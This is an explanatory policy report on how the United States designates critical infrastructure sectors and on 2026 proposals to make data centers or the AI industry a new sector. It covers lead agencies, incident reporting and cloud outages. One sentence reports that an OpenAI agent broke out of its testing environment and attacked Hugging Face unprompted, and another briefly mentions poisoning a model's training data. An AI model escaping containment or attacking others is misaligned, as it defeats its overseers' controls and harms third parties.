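# Critical infrastructure protection and proposals to designate AI and data centers as critical infrastructure

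## How the United States designates and protects critical infrastructure

Critical infrastructure is the United States government's term for systems the country cannot do without for long, such as the electricity grid, drinking water, hospitals, payment networks and telephone lines. Private companies own much of it. The federal government sorts these industries into sixteen sectors and gives each a lead agency, which helps the owners find and reduce risks, mostly through cooperation. Artificial intelligence has no sector of its own. Companies in the existing sectors use it, and the data centers that run it get their power, water and network links from those sectors. In 2026 several groups asked the government to make data centers, or the whole AI industry, a new sector. The benefit to them would depend on what the framework does for the industries already in it, which is less than the term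 "critical infrastructure" suggests.

### A definition built on loss

Congress wrote the legal definition in 2001, shortly after the September 11 attacks. Under 42 U.S.C. 5195c, critical infrastructure means systems and assets, "whether physical or virtual," so vital that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a debilitating impact on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. An industry therefore qualifies because of the harm the country would suffer if it stopped working, not the harm it might do while working normally. The definition easily covers a data center burning down, but it covers the theft of a company's model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, awkwardly at best, because the original keeps running after a thief copies it.

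The definition has also proved hard to apply. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes how the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tried to list the nation's critical assets. The list grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, when it included petting zoos and water parks. A later, stricter list held 1,404 assets in 2021, 88 of them in the top tier, but officials and companies told government auditors that it was of little use.

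### From PPD-21 to NSM-22

Presidential directives define the sector list. President Obama set the current sixteen sectors in 2013 in Presidential Policy Directive 21 (PPD-21), which also shifted the emphasis from protecting particular sites to keeping services running through any hazard. Congress wrote the lead agencies' duties into law in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2021, and section 9002 of the act required DHS to review the sector list. In its November 2021 report, DHS recommended a regular process for reassessing the sectors and considered adding space and the bioeconomy, but it did not formally propose either.

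On April 30, 2024, President Biden replaced PPD-21 with National Security Memorandum 22 (NSM-22), the *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (White House, 2024). Biden kept all sixteen sectors and pushed harder than Obama had for minimum security requirements.

NSM-22 appears still to be in force, but its future is uncertain. In March 2025 President Trump ordered a review of it in the White House's *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (2025). The executive order gave the national security adviser 180 days to recommend which infrastructure policies to revise, rescind or replace, and left NSM-22 in place in the meantime. A year later the Congressional Research Service reported that the resulting policy documents were not yet available. The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026), which the same order required, came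 out in June and does not mention NSM-22. It does call for simpler governance across the infrastructure sectors, with fewer redundant advisory bodies and revised risk assessments, so proposals for a seventeenth sector would go to an administration that has said it wants less structure. In late November the administration announced a further "whole-of-government" push in the White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

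These are the sixteen sectors and their lead agencies under NSM-22:

| Lead agency | Sectors |
|---|---|
| Homeland Security | Chemical; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; emergency services; information technology; nuclear reactors, materials and waste |
| Homeland Security, jointly | Government services and facilities (with the General Services Administration); transportation systems (with the Department of Transportation) |
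| Defense | Defense industrial base |
| Energy | Energy |
| Treasury | Financial services |
| Agriculture, with Health and Human Services | Food and agriculture |
| Health and Human Services | Healthcare and public health |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Water and wastewater systems |

Data centers already fall partly within two of the sectors in this table. Mark Montgomery (2026), a retired rear admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, told a House subcommittee in April that data centers and cloud services "fall in part under both" the communications and the information technology sectors. DHS leads both and has delegated the daily work for nine of its ten sectors to its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). AI developers also plausibly fit in the information technology sector, since the government's description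 of it includes software developers and service providers.

### How an industry becomes a sector

The process starts at CISA, whose director also serves as national coordinator for critical infrastructure. Under NSM-22 the director assesses whether the current sectors and lead agencies still make sense. For the 2021 review CISA drew up four criteria for judging a candidate. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone*, a 2026 report by a nonprofit that favors an AI sector, sets them out roughly as follows:

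1. The candidate is a coherent sector, meaning that its facilities and networks do the same kind of job for the country.
2. Disrupting it would do debilitating harm to national security, the economy, or public health or safety.
3. Existing rules, policies and governance do not adequately manage the risks that run across it.
4. It would benefit in a meaningful way from the coordination that comes with designation.

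The first two criteria follow from the statute. The other two concern whether creating a new sector would accomplish anything, so an industry can be vital to the country and still fail them. The third criterion is the hardest for data centers to meet because two existing sectors already cover them in part.

CISA's assessment goes to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who consults the other lead agencies and the president's homeland security adviser and then makes a recommendation to the president. NSM-22 is slightly unclear about who decides, because one passage has the Secretary "approve changes" to the sectors as well as recommend them, but in practice presidents have set the list by directive. Congress could also designate a sector by statute, and members have introduced bills to do so for space. Agreement within the government can be slow. Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of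 homeland security who worked on the space question, explained in CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that every agency has to accept which of them will be in charge.

NSM-22 requires the Secretary to revisit the sectors "periodically" but sets no interval. The review that DHS sent to Congress in November 2021 is now five years old and predates ChatGPT and most of the data center boom. A new review would be timely whether or not the AI proposals are adopted.

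### What a lead agency does

A lead agency is formally called a sector risk management agency, or SRMA. The Department of Energy, for example, is the SRMA for the energy sector and its everyday contact in Washington. It chairs the council of government bodies concerned with energy, passes threat intelligence to utilities and to oil and gas companies, offers them technical help, and supports the response to incidents. Every two years it must assess the sector's most serious risks in consultation with the companies and write a plan for reducing them. An official of at least assistant secretary rank must be accountable for this work.

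Energy's designation as a critical infrastructure sector does not allow the Department of Energy to give orders to utilities. The Secretary of Energy can require operators to take emergency measures during a declared grid security emergency, but that power comes from a separate statute, 16 U.S.C. 824o-1, which has its own definition of critical electric infrastructure. The Secretary would keep the power even if a president removed energy from the list of critical infrastructure sectors.

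SRMAs vary considerably in how well they do their work. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2023 that only the Environmental Protection Agency had procedures for tracking whether its efforts were effective. Officials at the SRMAs blamed limited resources and the voluntary nature of companies' participation. In communications, one of the two sectors that cover data centers, the latest public plan Montgomery could find dates from 2015. CISA gave the auditors a newer one in September 2025 but does not appear to have posted it online.

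### What designation brings, and what needs another law

Designation gives companies in a sector a federal contact, a council, warnings about threats, and often free services such as vulnerability scanning, help with incident response and some security software. Companies can decline all of this support, and the government can also withdraw it. *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources* (Alger) reports that CISA has been withdrawing some of it.

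Binding security rules come from separate legal authority, not from a sector's designation as critical infrastructure. The chemical sector is an example. Until July 2023, CISA ran a mandatory program, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, to keep terrorists from exploiting dangerous chemicals. The program's legal authority then lapsed because a bill to extend it, which the House had passed 409 to 1, stalled in the Senate. Chemicals remained a designated sector with the same lead agency and, for a time, the same inspectors, but they could now only offer advice.

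By contrast, Congress gave the Transportation Security Administration, another part of DHS, power to regulate pipeline operators when it created the department in 2002. For years the agency preferred voluntary standards. In 2021 a ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline Company disrupted gasoline supplies on the East Coast for nearly a week. Because the agency already had the legal authority, it was able to quickly order operators to report cyber incidents, appoint a cybersecurity coordinator and submit risk assessments.

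Some advocates of an AI sector nonetheless see designation as a route to minimum security standards. Americans for Responsible Innovation says designation would, among other things, allow the development of AI-specific security standards. The White House memorandum partly supports this view. In it, Biden called minimum requirements "a primary responsibility of the Federal Government" and directed every SRMA to develop them for its sector. But the agencies must act in ways "consistent with their authorities," and where those authorities fall short, the SRMA must draft a proposal asking Congress for new ones. Lawyers at Freshfields, an international law firm, also read the memorandum to mean that mandatory requirements in the sectors DHS leads depend on regulators' existing powers or on new legislation.

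So an SRMA for AI would have a duty to write minimum requirements, but its status as an SRMA would not let it impose them on an unwilling company. The nonprofit's recommendations fit that reading, since it separately asks Congress to empower the executive branch to set security baselines. One way the government can get around this limit is by attaching conditions to federal money. NSM-22 directs agencies to write security conditions into grants, loans and contracts where the law permits, which would reach any AI company that wants federal business.

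### Singling out one company

A single sector can include both a giant cloud provider and a small software firm, so sector membership doesn't show how important an organization is. NSM-22 therefore has CISA keep a list of systemically important entities, meaning organizations whose disruption could cause nationally significant, cascading harm. The list is not public. Federal agencies use it to decide whom to help first, and regulators are to consider it, where appropriate, when they apply risk management requirements.

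CISA has recently worked in much this way. In *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements*, Starks (2026) reported in November that the agency had chosen about 100 vital companies for targeted talks on hardening their systems. CISA could hold similar talks with a cloud provider or an AI developer without a new sector for it.

### Where government and companies meet

From 2006, companies and government bodies met mainly through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). Under it, each sector had two councils, one for companies and trade associations and one, led by the SRMA, for government bodies. Federal law ordinarily requires advisory committees to meet in the open and keep public records. CIPAC's main benefit was an exemption from these rules, because a company will not discuss an unrepaired weakness in its network at a public meeting.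 Many sectors also have an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), an industry body organized independently of CIPAC, through which companies exchange warnings.

DHS ended CIPAC in March 2025 as part of broader cuts to advisory bodies that also eliminated the department's Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board. The company councils could still meet by themselves, but they were no longer promised confidentiality when they met with the government. According to Montgomery, industry leaders canceled meetings and declined to share a cyber working group's findings.

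The gap lasted more than a year. On July 1, 2026, DHS unveiled a successor called ANCHOR-CI, short for Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure, according to FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026). HSToday's *CISA Announces New Advisory Council to Strengthen Partnerships and Secure Critical Infrastructure* reports that it allows for four kinds of council: single-sector, multi-sector, industry and regional. ANCHOR-CI's first term runs two years, and the Secretary can extend it.

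Two features matter for AI. An industry council seems to offer a forum to companies that are in the same business but different sectors. Hayden told CyberScoop that ANCHOR-CI lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors, a much lighter step than a presidential designation. Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's National Risk Management Center, considers it an open question whether the new arrangement works better than CIPAC.

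### The duty to report cyber incidents

Sector membership will carry one binding duty for some companies. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) directs CISA to make certain critical infrastructure companies report serious cyber incidents and ransom payments. CISA proposed the detailed rule in April 2024. The draft covers any company in the sixteen sectors that exceeds a size threshold, based on employees or revenue. It also covers companies that meet sector-specific tests, such as suppliers of certain information technology products to the federal government. Companies determine for themselves which sector they belong to.

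The rule was still unfinished in mid-2026. CISA had planned public meetings early in the year to hear how it might narrow the rule's scope and lighten its burden, but a DHS shutdown delayed them until June 15–18, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *CISA Publishes CIRCIA Meeting Schedule* (2026). If CISA keeps the draft's approach, a large data center operator or AI developer will probably have to report as a member of the information technology sector, whether or not AI becomes its own sector.

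## The case for managing AI within the existing sectors

Supporters of managing AI within the existing sectors see it as a tool whose potential for harm depends on the equipment or decisions an operator lets it influence. They argue that operators and their sector agencies understand that equipment and those decisions better than a new agency for AI would. When a bank buys software to detect fraud, for example, its regulators can still examine the bank much as they did before.

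### What AI does in infrastructure now

Financial firms use AI widely. The Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence: Use and Oversight in Financial Services* (2025) found them using it to automate trading, judge creditworthiness, answer customers and detect fraud. Regulators mostly supervise these uses under existing laws and through ordinary examinations.

Electricity companies have been more cautious. In July 2025 MIT Technology Review reported that the operator of most of California's grid would pilot Genie, a program that uses generative AI to analyze reports of equipment outages. Engineers had been scanning these reports by hand, sometimes a few hundred of them, and calculating how each outage would affect the power supply. The software could in principle later make some grid decisions by itself.

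Water utilities were probably further behind, at least until recently. In early 2024, *Critical Risks*, from the free-market Mercatus Center at George Mason University, judged that AI was not yet widely used in water, power or pipelines.

The federal government now wants operators to move faster. *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026) reported in September that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was urging chief executives to monitor the AI agents in their infrastructure. Agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, so they bring AI closer to the controls.

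### Advice and control

An AI system that advises an operator carries different risks from one that acts on equipment, even if the model inside is identical. Suppose a city utility can supply 950 megawatts from its power plants and imports, and owns a battery that can add 100 megawatts for two hours. A forecasting model predicts that tomorrow evening's demand will peak at 900 megawatts. The true peak will be 1,000, because a heat wave is coming and the model's training data contained few like it. (The figures are invented.)

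In the advisory version, the forecast appears on an operator's screen. She notices that it is lower than today's peak even though tomorrow will be hotter, so she keeps the battery full. The next evening the battery supplies the missing 50 megawatts, which it can do for four hours, and customers notice nothing.

If the same forecast goes straight to the controls, the software calculates that the utility won't need the battery in the evening, since 900 is less than 950. It sells the stored energy in the afternoon. When demand reaches 1,000 megawatts, the battery is empty, and the utility has to find 50 megawatts from its neighbors at short notice or cut off some customers. The forecast is no worse than before, but the automated system has sold the reserve that would have covered the error.

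Human review can fail, because an operator who has approved three hundred good forecasts in a row may approve the bad one too, with the same result as full automation. An automated system can also be fairly safe without human review. If a fixed rule outside the model kept the battery at least half full until the evening peak, the utility would have 100 megawatt-hours left, enough to cover the gap for two hours.

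Choosing among these safeguards requires knowledge of the battery, the reserves, the local weather and how the control room operators work, but little knowledge of neural networks. The utility has that knowledge, and its regulators have some of it. This seems to be a stronger reason to manage AI within the existing sectors than any argument about bureaucratic tidiness.

The government's most detailed advice on such systems takes the same approach. In December 2025 CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and switches. The agencies advise operators to understand AI's particular risks, consider whether a job needs AI, test and govern the systems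 they adopt, and make sure people can step in when a system fails. They add that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these settings.

The agencies also advise operators to ask vendors what AI their products contain, because a manufacturer can add AI to a controller or a software update without the operator choosing it. All of the agencies' advice is voluntary. A small water utility with one part-time technician may never read it, and even if it does, it has little leverage over a large vendor.

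### The 2024 framework and what became of it

The Biden administration had tried to cover the whole chain of companies behind an AI system. In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Department of Homeland Security to turn a general federal guide to AI risk into guidelines for infrastructure owners. DHS published them in April 2024 and sorted the risks into three kinds:

- **Attacks using AI.** A criminal uses a model to find a weakness in a utility's network.
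- **Attacks on AI systems.** An intruder corrupts a fraud detector's training data so that it ignores certain transfers.
- **Failures in design or use.** A utility relies on a model in conditions it was not built for, as in the heat wave above.

The categories are still useful, though recent events have blurred them. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent broke out of its testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This was an attack using AI, but it was also a failure of design, because no person had ordered it.

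In November 2024 DHS followed with its *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*, which divided duties among five groups:

| Group | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Cloud and computing providers | Vet suppliers, control access, secure data centers, watch for suspicious activity |
| AI developers | Build in security from the start, test for dangerous capabilities, support independent assessment of riskier models |
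| Infrastructure owners and operators | Secure their own systems, protect customer data, disclose how they use AI, monitor its performance |
| Civil society, including universities | Research risks, help develop standards and tests |
| Public sector | Protect individual rights, advance standards, use AI responsibly in public services |

In the utility example, the developer would be responsible for testing the forecasting model, and the utility for noticing that the model's forecasts went wrong in hot weather. The framework imposed no legal duty on either.

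President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, and DHS eliminated the AI safety board that had helped write the framework. The framework was voluntary, so there was no rule to repeal, but the order and the board had given companies a reason to follow it, and both were gone. The framework is now best read as a record of how the Biden administration would have divided the work.

### Policy since 2025

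The Trump administration dropped Biden's order but has also worked largely through existing institutions. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* describes an approach that governs AI mainly through cybersecurity, national security, infrastructure and procurement policy, without a separate regulatory regime for AI.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, proposed an AI information sharing and analysis center, or AI-ISAC. DHS would lead it, working with the Commerce Department's AI standards center and the national cyber director. Most ISACs serve one industry, but this one would have passed warnings about AI security threats across all the critical infrastructure sectors, giving them a shared view of AI risks without making AI a sector.

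Later policy seems to have superseded the proposal. The president's main order on AI and cybersecurity, issued eleven months later, creates a clearinghouse for software flaws and does not mention an AI-ISAC. The two jobs overlap only in part. If attackers found a way to manipulate a popular medical model, an ISAC could warn hospitals, but the clearinghouse might have nothing to patch. Constantin reports that in November 2026 the administration's AI task force was still discussing national standards under which AI developers would report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information.

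That order is Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It treats infrastructure companies mainly as users who need better defenses. It directs DHS, through CISA, to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools. Where appropriate, those tools can include frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

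Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency also uses classified tests to decide which AI models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models." Developers may choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. They can work with the government to pick those partners, so that defenders of critical infrastructure can use the model early. The order states that nothing in this part authorizes mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

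The clearinghouse became Gold Eagle, which the White House (2026) announced in July. The order had directed the Treasury to form it in consultation with the national cyber director, the National Security Agency and CISA. Companies increasingly use AI to scan the same widely used software for flaws, which can duplicate work and overwhelm the software's maintainers with reports. Gold Eagle is supposed to coordinate the scanning, verify reported flaws, decide which matter most, and get patches to the companies that need them.

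The White House said Gold Eagle had already begun receiving and ranking vulnerabilities. Outsiders knew little else at its launch. *Gold Eagle Initiative*, a note from the American law firm McDonald Hopkins, said that the system was not open to the public and that it was not yet clear how it would work.

Electric utilities show how such a program can run through an existing sector. S&P Global (2026) reported that the administration contacted the industry earlier in the year, when Anthropic, OpenAI and others were close to releasing models that could help both attackers and defenders. Officials encouraged utility executives to talk to the developers about the consequences for energy. Michael Coe of the American Public Power Association, which represents local utilities, said that patches would now have to arrive as quickly as AI finds the flaws. His association was already using Department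 of Energy money to assess its members' office networks and operational technology.

Coe's condition is hard to meet, because patching a controller can require stopping the equipment it runs. Gold Eagle is also aimed mainly at attackers who exploit software flaws. It would not help the utility whose model was wrong about a heat wave, because that model would be working as its developer built it.

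### Andersen's position

Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, has argued against treating AI as critical infrastructure in its own right. GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure* quotes him describing AI as something "generated and derived from" what critical infrastructure provides. He said the communications networks and data centers that support AI are "probably critical."

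The legal definition of critical infrastructure is based on the harm that losing a system would cause, which gives some support to managing AI within the existing sectors. If a fire destroys a data center, it stops the AI services running there, along with the hospital records and payment systems that share the building. A developer with a spare copy of its model can restart it elsewhere if it can find enough chips, power and network capacity. In that case, the scarce resource is physical capacity, which the government can protect without deciding whether a model is infrastructure.

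Andersen also doubts that naming whole industries helps much. He wants CISA to focus on "crown jewels," the specific systems whose disruption would do the most damage. In June he gave the example of a large bank, whose process for bulk payments matters far more to the country than its branch two blocks away, according to CyberScoop's *CISA is rethinking how it prioritizes risks and vulnerabilities* (2026).

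Andersen thinks an earlier program failed for the same reason. Under a 2013 executive order, the government told certain companies that an attack on them could be catastrophic. He says these "Section 9" designations gave officials too little detail for a useful conversation about risk. He would rather tell a company which of its functions is vital, identify the equipment that supports that function, and agree on a measurable level of resilience. For AI, that would mean finding the data centers that run emergency dispatch or clear payments, and worrying less about those that generate advertising images.

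The right assets are hard to identify. The Congressional Research Service traces this problem to the Second World War, when Allied planners often struggled to pick out the factories and systems on which the Axis economy depended. The enemy economy also adapted even when the bombing succeeded. More recently, several states told federal auditors that they lacked the expertise to model what would happen if an asset failed. Cloud computing probably makes identifying the right assets harder, because a provider can move a customer's work between buildings in minutes.

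Andersen's view may also not outlast his tenure. Trump has nominated Michael LoSapio, the chief information security officer of the software company Palantir, to lead CISA, according to McKay (2026), in *Who’s Going to Protect America’s Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*

### Narrowing "critical" before regulating

The Mercatus Center reaches a similar conclusion out of concern about regulation. In its paper, the center accepts that AI in vital systems may need government action, possibly including rules, but argues that the current sectors are far too broad to build rules on because the government designed them for sharing information. Including many companies does little harm if they only receive warnings, but it can do a lot of harm if membership brings legal duties.

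The paper gives persuasive examples of how large and broad the existing sectors are. CISA's profile of the chemical sector includes perfume and vehicle paint, and the transportation sector includes ride-sharing. By CISA's figures, the chemical, commercial facilities and healthcare sectors together account for more than half of the economy, though their shares may overlap.

Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar intended their 2023 bill to regulate only AI with a significant effect on the "direct management and operation" of critical infrastructure. Mercatus argues that the text would also have covered driverless taxis and the software that manages cooling in data centers. The bill did not become law. Mercatus expects broad bills like this to leave regulators without priorities and companies unsure whether the rules apply to them, and in the worst case to regulate AI across most of the economy.

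Mercatus wants Congress to define a short list of systemically important infrastructure and attach any AI rules to that list. It fears that a list under CISA's control would grow, so it wants firm limits in law. Andersen instead wants CISA to have flexible conversations about particular assets. The Mercatus argument applies only indirectly to a new AI sector, because designation by itself imposes few duties. The risk is that Congress adds duties later, as it did when it tied cyber incident reporting to the existing sectors.

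### A failure that crosses sectors

The main objection to this approach is that each sector agency watches one industry, while one AI model can serve many. Suppose a bank, a hospital, and a utility use the same model to check transfers, schedule staff, and plan maintenance, respectively. The developer then releases a faulty update. The Treasury hears about delayed payments, the health department about understaffed wards, and the Department of Energy about missed repairs. Each problem looks modest, and it may take days for anyone to connect them.

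Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants AI designated as a critical infrastructure sector, argues that a single attack on the technology behind AI could spread harm across several industries, according to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026). Even the Mercatus Center acknowledges that when companies adapt a general-purpose model, the systems they build from it can inherit its weaknesses.

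Ordinary software has already failed in this way. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks on the same day. That outage was immediately obvious because the machines stopped, but a fault that left an AI model running with slightly worse answers would be harder to notice.

Defenders of the existing sectors can reply that CISA, as national coordinator, is already responsible for spotting such patterns, and that a new sector agency would not know what was happening inside hospitals or utilities either. CrowdStrike's product already fell within the information technology sector, and that did not prevent the outage. Defenders can also say that operators are better protected if each can work without the model, as the December 2025 guidance advises. A bank with a backup method for checking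 transfers, for example, can keep checking them without knowing that a hospital has the same problem.

I find the point about backups persuasive for equipment, where operators have long planned for failures. It is weaker where staff have lost the skill to do the work by hand or are now too few to do it. The reply also depends on agencies being able to examine the companies that supply the AI, and some cannot. In its 2025 report on finance, the Government Accountability Office found that the credit union regulator lacked authority to examine credit unions' technology suppliers, where a shared fault would begin.

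Biden's revoked order had offered a partial remedy. It required the agencies responsible for each sector to assess AI risks at least once a year and send the results to DHS, which would have given one department a view of all sixteen sectors. CISA is now poorly placed to build that view alone. *CISA head says agency must change quickly* (Smalley, 2026) reports that it lost about a third of its staff in the first year of the Trump administration, although some 250 recruits were awaiting security clearances in September. Public discussions of the White House's AI task force have left CISA out, and *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who say the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency.

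In November, task force members did at least discuss how infrastructure companies could disclose attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences, Constantin reports. Meanwhile, the 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats was due to expire in December.

*CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers* (Geller, 2026) reports that Andersen is looking for generalists who can move between problems from day to day. Hiring them may help CISA notice faults that cross sectors. But the case for leaving AI with the existing sectors rests on detailed knowledge of each industry, and CISA, which handles the daily work for about half of the sectors, would have fewer specialists to provide it.

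## The case for making data centers or the AI industry a new sector

Supporters of a new sector want one agency to be clearly responsible for the data centers and AI models that many industries now share. They disagree about how much of the AI industry the new sector should include.

### Three proposals

*Securing the Stack* (June 2026), a report by the American Security Project, a Washington research group, makes the narrowest proposal: adding large AI data centers as the seventeenth sector. For a size threshold, it points to Executive Order 14318, which President Trump signed in July 2025 to speed up permits. The order defines a data center project as one that needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI work.

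Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies suggested putting data centers and cloud providers in one sector, since mostly the same companies own both. He was answering questions at a House hearing in April, according to CyberScoop's *Congress, industry ponder government posture for protecting data centers*. His sector would apparently include data centers that don't run AI.

The broadest proposal came from Americans for Responsible Innovation in August. Its AI sector would include the organizations and facilities whose main purpose is to develop, train, deploy or run AI systems. It would cover chip designers and factories, data centers, frontier model developers and their model weights, and the platforms that deliver AI to customers. Power plants and fiber-optic lines built specifically for AI data centers would also count.

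| Proposed sector | Lead agency | Powers and duties sought |
|---|---|---|
| AI data centers (American Security Project) | CISA | Minimum cyber and physical security standards; incident reporting under CIRCIA; a permanent body to map data centers' dependence on water and power |
| Data centers and cloud providers (Montgomery) | None mentioned in accounts of the hearing | Coordinated federal oversight; baseline standards for new sites |
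| The whole AI industry (Americans for Responsible Innovation) | An SRMA specifically for AI, which the group does not name | Enforceable security standards; incident reporting under CIRCIA; intelligence assessments; help with financing, permits and supply chains |

The American Security Project says the president could create the sector it proposes by amending NSM-22. It also offers H.R. 5927, a bill in Congress, as an alternative. But by the group's description, the bill would extend the Defense Production Act, which lets the president steer industry toward national defense needs, to certain AI projects. Extending the act is different from creating a sector and giving it a lead agency.

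The group's complaint that data centers now face several lead agencies is only partly right. CISA does the daily work for both the information technology and the communications sectors, so under the group's plan data centers would keep the lead agency they already have. The complaint fits their electricity and water supplies better, because the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency lead those sectors.

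### The House hearing of April 29

The cybersecurity subcommittee of the House Homeland Security Committee took up the question on April 29, 2026. Its chairman, Andy Ogles, said the current framework does not make clear which agency should lead the response to an attack on a major data center. Representative Vince Fong asked the four witnesses whether the United States should follow the United Kingdom, which already treats data centers as a separate sector.

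Montgomery argued that data centers, space systems and telecommunications should each be a sector, according to Nimitz Tech (2026), a newsletter that summarized the hearing question by question. When another member asked what standards new data centers should meet, he named safe distances around the buildings, protection from drones, and cybersecurity and supply chain rules based on federal guidance.

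Montgomery's written testimony is much more cautious. In it, he asks Congress to require CISA to assess where data centers and cloud infrastructure belong in the current framework, so that members can judge whether they need more support. The testimony recommends only one new sector, space, with NASA in charge.

Samuel Visner, who chairs the board of the Space Information Sharing and Analysis Center, agreed with Montgomery. He called it "absolutely necessary" to find a way to regard data centers as critical infrastructure and protect them accordingly. Visner was there to discuss satellites, and his written testimony mentions data centers only as a service that companies may one day run in orbit (Visner, 2026).

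Robert Mayer of USTelecom, a trade association for broadband companies, was favorable but asked for less. He saw a benefit in having data centers work together "as a unique coordinating council." The government can probably arrange that without a new sector, because ANCHOR-CI allows for industry councils. In his written testimony, Mayer urged Congress to align agencies' existing powers over supply chain security before adding overlapping requirements.

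Scott Algeier, who runs the information technology sector's ISAC, took no side, as CyberScoop reported. He told the panel that data centers were "integrated already into the critical infrastructure discussions" and that his organization had a special interest group for them. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, reported that all the witnesses agreed on copying the United Kingdom, but it quotes the same remark from Algeier, in which he described the present arrangement and didn't ask for a new one.

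No data center operator testified, although Algeier's ISAC has operators among its members. According to his written testimony, CISA had been studying how other industries depend on data centers and wanted to meet his data center group, but a government shutdown furloughed the CISA team and the meetings did not take place. The study might have provided the best evidence yet on whether data centers meet CISA's test for a new sector.

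### Whether AI is one sector

Americans for Responsible Innovation uses the four criteria in CISA's test to argue for an AI sector. The group says AI companies form a coherent sector because chips, data centers, models and delivery platforms all contribute to one product.

That is true of a supply chain, but CISA asks whether a sector's assets do a common job for the country. A chip factory and a chatbot company do different jobs, and the factory also makes chips for other uses. Cloud providers are even harder to place. Customers may use the same building to train a language model, store hospital records and run an airline's booking system, so its "main purpose" may change as its customers change. The group seems to recognize this difficulty, since it asks CISA and the government's standards institute to work out which companies belong.

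The proposal would also create overlaps between sectors. A gas plant built to power an AI campus would fall in the AI sector under the group's definition, but the Department of Energy would still see it as energy infrastructure.

These problems don't rule out a new sector, because existing sectors such as chemicals are defined at least as loosely. The American Security Project's definition is easier to apply, since an official can check a site's power demand.

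### What outages have shown

CISA also asks whether disrupting the sector would do debilitating harm. Americans for Responsible Innovation points to AI's growing role in government, defense, finance and energy, and to the small number of companies whose models others build on. The evidence comes from three kinds of event and mostly concerns cloud computing in general.

The first was an accident at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on October 19, 2025, customers of its Northern Virginia region lost access to DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services rely on. Amazon Web Services' *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to a program that ran in several copies to keep the database's internet addresses up to date. One copy fell behind and wrote an old list of addresses over a newer one. Another copy then deleted the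 old list as out of date, which left no addresses, so other systems could not connect to the database.

Engineers restored the addresses in under three hours, but the disruption lasted about fourteen and a half. Servers already running kept going, but customers had trouble starting new ones until the afternoon. People phoning companies that used Amazon's call center service heard busy tones or silence. Even outside Virginia, users of Amazon's data warehouse in every region could not run queries with one type of login for about an hour and a half, because the software relied on a system in Virginia to check it.

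Montgomery lists Venmo, AT&T, Delta and Zoom among the companies affected by the Amazon outage and says it may have cost the world economy billions of dollars. Converge Digest counts more than 75 affected Amazon services, including SageMaker, which customers use to build and run machine learning models. But AI was a small part of the outage, which would have been nearly as bad if SageMaker had kept working. The outage is good evidence that the country depends on a few cloud providers.

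Iran's drone strikes in March 2026 were deliberate and did more lasting damage. Montgomery counts two Amazon data centers as targets, and the American Security Project counts three. The counts probably differ because drones "directly struck" two sites in the United Arab Emirates, while another landed near a third site, in Bahrain, and damaged it, according to an Amazon statement reported by Fortune (2026). The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and in some cases water used to fight the fires did further damage.

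Montgomery says the outage left millions of people in Dubai and Abu Dhabi unable to use transportation, food delivery and financial services. Amazon said at the end of April that repairs in both countries would take several months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026). Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reports that Amazon then still listed 37 services in the Emirates as disrupted.

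Customers' losses depended heavily on where they kept their data. StatusGator's *Minor Amazon Web Services outage* reproduces an undated notice in which Amazon said it could not restore data held only in one of its three Emirati zones. Most customers, however, had restarted in other regions from backups or surviving copies. The American Security Project describes the sites as "AI-capable," but the losses Montgomery describes were again those of a general cloud failure. The sites were also abroad, and the group notes that no legal framework defines the U.S. government's obligations to American-linked data centers in other countries.

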